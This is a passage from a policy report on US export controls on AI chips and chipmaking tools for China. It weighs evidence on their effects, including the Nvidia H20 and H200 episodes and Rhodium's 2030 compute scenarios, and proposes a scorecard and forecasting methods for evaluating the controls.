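CSIS cites one estimate that Beijing and local governments have put $150 billion into the chip drive that began in 2014. The national fund's 2024 phase was worth about $47.5 billion, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, or 1.8 times the original fund. But China's economy also grew to about 1.8 times its 2014 size in dollar terms over those ten years, so the larger fund does not by itself show greater effort.

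Chinese toolmakers supplied 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, which passed the Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent. CSIS's earlier study of the industry, which ended with data for 2023, found no boom that the controls could explain. Its later study found that the controls had clearly accelerated the switch to Chinese tools, and both findings can be right for the years they cover.

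Stockpiling could have produced part of the jump in Chinese toolmakers' market share, however. Suppose Chinese toolmakers sell $15 billion of equipment a year and foreign ones sell $85 billion, so the Chinese share is 15 percent. If customers stockpile foreign equipment because they fear new controls, and foreign sales rise to $115 billion, the Chinese share falls to 12 percent (15/130). If customers then use up their stockpiles and foreign sales fall to $55 billion, the Chinese share nearly doubles to 21 percent (15/70), even though Chinese sales have not changed.

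The same arithmetic applies to a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will have half of the domestic AI chip market in 2026. Banning Nvidia's best chips would raise that share even if Huawei's output stood still. (Huawei's output has in fact grown a great deal.)

The new equipment is also mostly of kinds the controls don't restrict. Chinese firms now supply 40 percent of the market for etching and thin-film tools, but CSIS thinks these gains probably come from older processes. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production. This hurts American toolmakers, and the experience may help Chinese ones move on to machines that are harder to make, but it adds little to China's AI compute for now.

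The controls also reduced the foreign help available to Chinese industry. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could help Chinese chipmakers plan advanced factories and fix problems in them, and industry sources told CSIS that the toolmakers sometimes did contract research on advanced processes. Foreign firms could generally also sell parts and expert advice to their Chinese competitors. This help would presumably have continued without the controls. CSIS suggests that the 2018–20 measures made China more eager to replace foreign tools without cutting off much foreign help, while the 2022 rules cut off the help when Chinese toolmakers could hardly absorb more money. That would explain why Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew more slowly after 2021, though CSIS says it cannot confirm this from its data.

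Huawei is the usual example of controls backfiring. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the company seemed headed for irreversible decline after 2019, but its Pura 70 phones contain 33 Chinese components and only 5 foreign ones. Its AI chips are weaker evidence of self-reliance, because Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get 2 million Ascend chiplets from TSMC, enough for 1 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two each.

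Evidence that the controls hurt China needs the same scrutiny. CSIS notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls". The October rules were in force for only the last twelve weeks of that year, so they cannot explain much of the fall.

### Solar panels and electric cars

CSIS uses two other industries to test the idea that free trade keeps China dependent. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and trained local suppliers. Its Shanghai factory now gets over 95 percent of its parts locally, and more than 60 of the factory's local suppliers also serve Tesla elsewhere. The local suppliers also sell to Tesla's Chinese rivals, which have reportedly hired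 most of Tesla's early Chinese employees.

These cases show that foreign companies can lose the Chinese market without any export controls. But CSIS says the cases don't establish that controls would have prevented the losses. Chipmaking equipment is also far more complex than solar equipment.

Both examples are also industries in which China succeeded. It had not succeeded in chips before 2018, when Chinese companies could buy most foreign chips freely and still preferred them to the domestic ones Beijing was subsidising. In 2025 Chinese chips met about 30 percent of domestic demand, against an official target of 70. Under free trade, China therefore became independent in two industries but stayed dependent in a third. As a rough guess, without the controls China would still have replaced older foreign chips and tools, though somewhat later, and would have kept buying advanced ones from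 abroad for longer.

### Lifting the bans on the H20 and H200

Washington has twice allowed sales of an Nvidia chip it had previously blocked. Each reversal is something like a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can use as if they had, because little else changed at the same time. The reversals give some idea of what Chinese companies would buy if they could.

The H20 ban of 2025 lasted only about three months, too short to affect AI models, since companies take months to install chips and longer to train a model on them. Washington's reasons for lifting it were related to Chinese demand. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, H20 sales were part of a bargain in which China agreed to license exports of rare earths. That is some evidence for the leverage argument, because China gave something up in a deal that included chips. Beijing then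 discouraged purchases of the H20, but this showed the government's preference rather than that of the companies, which had bought large numbers of the chip before the ban.

The H200 episode is more revealing. Washington cleared the chip for export to China on 13 January 2026, and within days Chinese customs had effectively barred it, according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Beijing approved over 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent on 28 January.

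American conditions then delayed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. Customers held off ordering during a security review, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not accepted a requirement to vet its customers. As of 24 February, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May Washington had approved about ten buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing's hesitation had stalled every sale.

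With two governments limiting the same trade, imports can be no larger than the smallest of three numbers:

imports = min(D, U, B)

where D is what Chinese companies want, U is what the United States allows and B is what Beijing allows. D was about 2 million, if the orders were genuine. U was 10 × 75,000, or 750,000. For B, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that approvals might total fewer than 200,000, for training only, because officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips. With these values, imports are at most 200,000. If Washington dropped its limit, they would stay at 200,000. If only Beijing dropped its own, they would rise to 750,000, and if both did, to 2 million. There is no single correct way to divide the missing 1.8 million between the two governments.

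The 2 million figure may be too high, because buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need. Prices are better evidence that the demand was real. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, although the chip was no longer new. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that needs no special permission, for more than $35 billion. These figures show that there was a shortage, but they don't establish which government caused it or how many H200s would have ended it.

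The number of chips delivered is also uncertain. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne cites two anonymous sources who said that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the previous year's street price of roughly $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. Even at half that price, it would buy only 128,000. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China, or the sources' figure was too high.

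None of this shows what Beijing would have done without the controls. Its import limits may be a reaction to them, in which case American policy partly caused Nvidia's lost sales. Or Beijing might have protected its chipmakers anyway, as the 2015 roadmap suggests. The licences also came with conditions, and Washington could withdraw them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the inconsistency of the two administrations' policies "the worst of both worlds". A buyer who expects another reversal may hoard chips or refuse to rely on them, and would probably do neither without controls.

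The episode is still a problem for Huang's argument, because the United States can't keep China dependent on American chips by offering to sell them if Beijing won't let its companies buy them. Using that dependence as leverage also tends to destroy it, as when the ZTE ban persuaded many Chinese companies to look for other suppliers.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group has estimated how two American policies would change the compute gap, measured as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. The first, which it calls transactional, lets Chinese developers rent American chips through the largest American cloud companies. The second, strict enforcement, closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

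| Policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The American lead peaks at 7 under the transactional policy. Rhodium puts the 2027 lead without strict enforcement at 6 or 7, depending on the comparison, so strict enforcement roughly doubles it.

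Large ratios make the spread look wider than it is. If American compute is the same in every case, a lead of 17 times means China has 6 percent as much, a lead of 5 means 20 percent, and a lead of 3 means 33 percent. Strict enforcement therefore lowers China's compute by about 14 percentage points of the American total if Chinese production is weak (20 to 6) and 13 if it is strong (33 to 20). Strong production adds about 14 points under strict enforcement (6 to 20) and 13 under the transactional policy (20 to 33). American policy and Chinese manufacturing matter about equally in 2030, although the jump from 5 to 17 makes manufacturing look much more important.

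The table can also be used to test the backfire argument. In the worst case, strict enforcement makes strong Chinese production certain, while the transactional policy would have kept it weak. The American lead in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. On these figures, backfire could cancel the benefit of strict enforcement by 2030 but not reverse it, and strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027. Strict enforcement would leave China with more compute than the transactional policy only if Chinese production beat Rhodium's optimistic case or kept accelerating after 2030.

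That conclusion depends on enforcement working. The estimates of smuggled and rented chips give little reason to assume it does, and Rhodium says that even the transactional policy makes sense only if Washington closes these channels. Chinese production depends on yields and high-bandwidth memory, both hard to forecast four years ahead. The leads also depend on how much the United States builds. If it builds 20 percent less than expected, a 17-fold lead falls to under 14-fold even if nothing changes in China. Chips that Chinese companies rent in American data centres may also count towards both countries' totals.

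Rhodium thinks a muddled mixture of the two scenarios is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and White House advisers who favour opposite policies keep gaining and losing influence. Beijing would meanwhile continue to replace American technology.

### Short and long timelines

The same delay can help or harm the United States, depending on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between the two countries. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, argues that if this happens in two or three years, China will lack the chips to use advanced AI widely. If it takes a decade or more, the paper argues, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls will have cost American companies revenue and helped create their competitors.

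Suppose the controls leave China with 40 percent less compute than it would have had until 2030, then 20 percent more from 2031 because its own industry has grown faster. If p is the chance that the decisive moment comes by 2030, the expected reduction in China's compute at that moment is

40p − 20(1 − p)

With p at 80 percent, this is a reduction of 28 percent. With p at 20 percent, China instead has 8 percent more compute when powerful AI arrives. The controls break even at a p of one third. Two people who agree about Chinese chip production can therefore disagree about the controls because one expects powerful AI sooner. Supporters of the controls should contest the assumption of a later 20 percent gain, since even Rhodium's optimistic case for Chinese production doesn't show such a gain by 2030.

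Very short timelines weaken the case for new controls too. A ban on chip sales does not affect the chips China already has, and it may take a year or two to affect AI models. Restrictions on chipmaking tools take longer, because the tools must first be used to make chips. New controls are most useful if the critical period begins after they take effect and ends before China catches up in manufacturing.

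The AI competition between the US and China may have no decisive moment. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, challenges Anthropic's assumption that only events in a two-year window will determine the outcome. If the benefits of AI come gradually, as companies and armed forces learn to use it, China loses roughly a year's worth of those benefits from a year's delay, and what both countries do over the following decade matters more.

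In that case, the value of the delay depends mostly on how the United States and its allies use it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $52.7 billion, compared with China's estimated $150 billion, and CSIS reports that most of the research funding is now on hold. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that no Western country can match China's scale alone, so allies would need to pool their demand and production.

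The controls also cost chip companies revenue in China, which CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* describes as a threat to the industry's research budgets, though American chip and equipment companies have so far increased their research spending. The report also finds that American and allied suppliers with a smaller presence in China can no longer follow its chip industry as closely, so the controls have made their effect harder to measure.

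## A fair test for chip controls

When the US government reviews its sanctions and export controls, it usually measures how much they hurt the target, not whether they achieved their aim. A fair test of the chip controls would measure both. It would also need an estimate of what would have happened without the controls, and rules that nobody can change after seeing the results.

### What the government measures now

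The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. In *Economic Sanctions* (2019), it defined effectiveness as the extent to which sanctions achieve their policy goals, such as a country giving up nuclear weapons. Officials at the Treasury, State and Commerce departments told GAO that their departments had not assessed this on their own. The departments studied the impact on targets, such as damage to a country's economy. Officials said they had trouble separating the effect of sanctions from other causes, and that the goals kept changing.

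Six years later, GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) examined the measures against Russia. GAO staff reviewed nearly 300 press releases to identify the measures' objectives. None of the three departments had tied its objectives to measurable outcomes with targets. Commerce estimated that Russia had imported $5 billion less in critical goods in 2023 than it had probably wanted, and that it was paying more than twice its pre-war prices for microelectronics, but Commerce had not set a target for either figure.

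GAO's trade data show why targets matter. World exports to Russia of 50 types of battlefield goods fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022 (a 40 percent drop), then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023 (33 percent below 2021). Commerce would have met a target of a 30 percent cut in both years but missed a target of 50 percent, so anyone setting the target afterwards could decide whether the controls had succeeded.

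Officials told GAO that the effects of export controls are hard to measure. GAO replied that agencies could still set targets, such as a specific cut in these imports. Such targets would be an improvement, but they would still rely on a before-and-after comparison. Commerce and Treasury agreed with the recommendations and State partly agreed, but GAO still listed all seven as open in June 2026.

Two senators asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the October 2022 chip rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. The resulting report, GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024), covers how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rules and how companies complied, but GAO did not assess whether the rules were achieving their objectives.

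### Evaluation bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several evaluation duties in 2026. The most thorough is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, which Greg Stanton and Darrell Issa introduced in April. It would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report on every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. For each control, the bureau would have to describe:

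- its original purpose
- its effects on China's armed forces, chip industry and AI
- its effect on American companies' revenue, and whether any lost sales went to allied or Chinese firms
- whether it had been, and remained, effective

The bureau would also have to list any controls that had failed to constrain China while disproportionately harming American industry, and it would have to publish the main report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 a week after it was introduced, according to the bill tracker LegiList.

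As introduced, the bill does not require the bureau to estimate what would have happened without each control, or set a threshold for calling one effective. Judging controls one at a time can also mislead. Suppose China cannot make a certain chip because it lacks both a machine and a type of memory, each under a separate control. Lifting either control alone would not let China make the chip, so an evaluator who considered each separately could conclude that both were useless.

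Other bills would produce useful data but would not show whether the controls work. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require a report on China's AI power, and Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) covers a 47–0 committee vote for a similar report. These reports would help establish what China has, but they would not estimate what it would have had without the controls.

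The AI OVERWATCH Act, the bill closest to becoming law, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, the act would also require Commerce to assess how chip exports change the military and cyber capabilities of countries of concern. If that provision survives, Commerce would have to study exports, which is only part of evaluating the controls.

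### A scorecard

A scorecard for the chip controls should follow the chain of effects from chips to strategic advantage, and then add the costs.

| Step | Measure | Source | Likely error | Possible distortion | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and tools | Yearly deliveries to Chinese owners, adjusted for performance | Customs data, company accounts, inspections | Misses smuggled goods | Smugglers mislabel shipments; Beijing blocks legal imports | What Chinese firms would have bought |
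| Compute | The most one Chinese developer can use in a training run, including rented chips | Cloud licences, power use, satellite images | Counts idle chips, misses some rentals | China hides clusters; an evaluator counts rented chips twice | Compute with free purchases and less pressure to build chips at home |
| Models | Lag in months on secret tests | Government and independent testers | Misses unreleased models | Developers train for the tests; testers pick subjects that suit them | Lag with more chips but the same copying |
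| Use of AI | Systems in service, customers turned away | Intelligence, procurement records, company data | Confuses announcements with use | Armed forces hide or exaggerate | Use with better models and more chips |
| Strategic advantage | Expected results of specified military and economic contests | War games, expert panels | Depends on guesses about future AI | Designers choose scenarios that favour their view | The same contests with a stronger China |
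| Costs | Lost sales and research, compliance, losses to allies | Company accounts, licence records | The AI boom hides losses | Companies exaggerate losses | Sales without the controls, allowing for Beijing's import limits |

BIS already has inspectors who visit foreign buyers to check on American goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 such checks on exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS selected roughly one in 14,600 of the about 9.3 million exports of all kinds in that time. It left 99 of the checks open for months or years, and inspectors never carried out 23 of those.

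BIS checks exports that it considers risky. That is a sensible way to catch smugglers, but the share of failed checks does not show what share of all exports goes astray. Checking a random sample would show that. If inspectors looked for 300 AI servers chosen at random from a list and found every one, an evaluator could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the servers on the list were missing. The list would have to include servers sold to other countries, such as Malaysia. The sample would still miss servers that smugglers never declare, so the evaluator would need to estimate those separately.

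How China's armed forces use AI is harder to measure than the country's chips or models. Evaluators could choose a few tasks in advance, such as sorting satellite images, and look for dated evidence that units in service use AI for them. Procurement notices would not be enough, because they show only what an army wants to buy. Even a good evaluator can offer little more than structured opinion about strategic advantage, and should label it as opinion.

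The test should record costs separately by who bears them and, for lost sales, who wins the business. When an American toolmaker loses a sale to a Dutch company, the revenue stays with an ally, but a sale lost to a Chinese company helps the industry that the controls are meant to hold back. Companies told GAO that uneven rules among allies hurt toolmakers more than chip designers, because toolmakers have more foreign competitors. The test should also count allies' costs, including lost sales in China and the expense of complying with American rules, partly because an ally that finds them too high may stop cooperating.

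### Setting the aim and the pass mark in advance

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's aim of "significantly" slowing Chinese frontier AI becomes testable once it has a number and a date. For example, the government could say that by the end of 2028 the best Chinese model should be appearing at least six months later than it would have without the controls. It could count a delay of less than two months as failure and anything in between as partial success.

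How much a control must achieve to pass the test should depend on its costs. A two-month delay might justify a cheap control but not an expensive one. The government should also compare the controls with other ways of achieving the same aim, as Baldwin recommends for sanctions.

Governments change their aims. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) observes that in 2025 and early 2026 the United States increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly for national security. A control that fails to slow Chinese AI might still be useful in trade talks. But a government that changes a control's aim should publish how the control performed against the old aim before it starts testing it against the new one.

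Evaluators should also publish ranges. If they estimate a delay of one to nine months, that could mean either success or failure by the standard above, and they should say the test is inconclusive. A single number can look more certain than it is. According to GAO, the Treasury estimated in December 2023 that Russia's economy was 5 percent smaller than forecasters had expected before the invasion. Four months later, after the International Monetary Fund had revised its projections, the estimate was just over 2 percent.

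### Which counterfactual?

"Did the controls work?" can mean several things, and each needs its own comparison. Suppose that China has 300 units of compute under the present rules, as in the example at the start of the report. An evaluator might estimate three alternatives:

| Alternative | China's compute | Result of comparing it with 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 500 | All the controls together removed 200 |
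| Only the October 2022 rules | 380 | The later rules removed 80 |
| Present rules, fully enforced | 220 | Weak enforcement let through 80 |

The comparison with no controls matters to someone who wants to abolish them, but an official deciding whether to keep the later rules needs the October 2022 comparison. The estimate for no controls should have two versions, with and without Beijing's own limits on imports, because Chinese companies might not have been free to buy everything they wanted.

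The last row helps distinguish a badly designed rule from a badly enforced one. Here, full enforcement would have removed 56 percent of China's compute instead of 40 percent, so hiring more inspectors might be worthwhile. If full enforcement would instead have left China with 290 units, more inspectors could achieve little and the government would need a different rule.

The chip controls have had failures of both design and enforcement. Nvidia's A800 and H800 reached China because of a design failure, since the rules allowed their sale when they were released. When servers reach China through a front company, enforcement has failed. Some failures are hard to classify, because a rule that no agency could enforce at a reasonable cost is also badly designed.

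An evaluator must also check that officials were applying the rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, it was still legally in effect a year later. An evaluator who read only the regulations might count it as a control that failed. Individual licences can also differ from the rules. Officials at other agencies told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions from licences without consulting them. BIS said the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

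### Independent evaluators and scored forecasts

BIS writes the rules, so it should not judge their success. The chip industry also has an interest in the outcome. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called for a "comprehensive evaluation" of the controls. The request is reasonable, but many of the association's members would gain from looser rules.

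The House bill would have the State Department's intelligence bureau do the evaluation. That choice has some merit, because the bureau dissented in 2002 from the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. However, it would have to coordinate its report with the head of BIS. GAO or the National Academies would be more independent, if they had a legal right to see licence records. In the 1980s the Pentagon did not give the Academies' panel the data behind the Pentagon's estimate of what controls had saved. The evaluators should also write the questions themselves, so that nobody narrows the inquiry before it starts, as air force officers did with the Strategic Bombing Survey.

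Officials and critics could also publish forecasts with probabilities and dates. A common way to grade these is the Brier score,

score = (p − x)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an official gives an 80 percent chance that Huawei will make fewer than 2 million AI chips in 2027, and a critic gives 30 percent. If Huawei makes 1.8 million, the official scores 0.04 and the critic 0.49.

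One wrong forecast proves little, since the critic may have been unlucky. Over 50 questions, the scores would show who understood the Chinese chip industry better. They could not directly test claims about a world without controls, because nobody can observe that world. But a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong about what China produces under the controls deserves less trust about what it would have produced without them.

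### How much one indicator can show

Some evidence is barely worth collecting because it would look much the same whether or not the controls worked. The value of an indicator depends on how much more likely it is in one case than in the other. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the controls bind ÷ its chance if they do not)

Here the controls "bind" if they leave Chinese developers with substantially fewer chips than they would otherwise have.

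Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent belief that the controls bind, or odds of 1. Months of careful testing then show that Chinese models are modestly behind American ones. The analyst thinks this result had a 0.6 chance of happening if the controls bind and a 0.5 chance if they do not, since American companies had a lead before the controls began. The odds rise to 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which raises the analyst's belief to only about 55 percent.

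Next, the analyst learns that banned chips cost far more on China's black market than elsewhere. The chance of a large premium is 0.7 if the controls bind and 0.1 if they do not. The odds that the controls bind therefore rise from 1.2 to 1.2 × 7 = 8.4, a probability of 89 percent. If the analyst had checked prices and found no large premium, the odds would have fallen to 1.2 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.4, a probability of 29 percent. Checking prices is a good test because either result would change the analyst's belief considerably.

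This calculation assumes that the model gap and the premium are independent once the analyst knows whether the controls bind, so that seeing one does not make the other more likely. An analyst who counted two newspaper reports of the same price as separate evidence would multiply by 7 again and reach 98 percent, even though the second report adds no information.

The result also depends on the figure of 0.1, which assumes that little besides binding American controls could cause a large premium, although China's own import limits could also cause one. If those limits raise the chance to 0.4 that a premium appears without binding American controls, the analyst's belief reaches only 68 percent. When the price of H200 servers tripled in mainland China in 2026, both governments were restricting supply, so 0.4 may be closer to the truth in that case.

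The 89 percent belief is only about chip scarcity. The premium does not show that China's frontier AI is slower, because the best laboratories may get the chips they need while smaller companies pay the high prices. Suppose the analyst thinks that scarcity caused by the controls has a 50 percent chance of delaying the best Chinese model by six months, and that no such delay is possible otherwise. The chance that the controls have caused the delay is then 0.89 × 0.5, or about 45 percent. To raise this estimate, the analyst would need evidence about the leading laboratories, such as training runs that they postponed because chips did not arrive.

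### Gaming, secrecy and urgency

One objection is that people will game any measure the government publishes. A Chinese laboratory could hold back a strong model until after the test date to avoid provoking tighter controls. If the scorecard counted refusals, BIS could improve its record by refusing many licence applications for harmless exports. Evaluators can limit this by using several measures and keeping some test questions secret. They should still publish the aim, the date and the pass mark, because publishing these mainly restrains the government.

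Secrecy is a harder problem. At BIS's request, the Inspector General blacked out the kinds of goods that inspectors had failed to check, so the public cannot tell whether the goods included chips. The goods were worth $1.75 million in total, about the price of four AI servers. Publishing what the government knows about smuggling routes would help smugglers. The House bill allows such details to go in a classified annex, but outsiders could not check it. BIS could at least give GAO dated, sealed forecasts to open and score a few years later.

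BIS would also have to prepare the test in private and publish the plan on the day it announced a new rule. Publishing the plan earlier would warn Chinese buyers that a rule was coming and give them time to stockpile. BIS put its 2022 and 2023 rules into force before the public could comment, partly to prevent stockpiling.

A government can impose controls now and still arrange to test them. This answers the most practical objection to testing, which is that if powerful AI arrives within two or three years, a government that waits for a conclusive study may miss the period when controls matter most. An 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips could be reviewed when it ends, and Congress could set the threshold for success in the same law. The new rule on remote access gives large data centres that already serve Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. Before then, BIS could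 ask them how much compute those customers rent, so that evaluators have a baseline.
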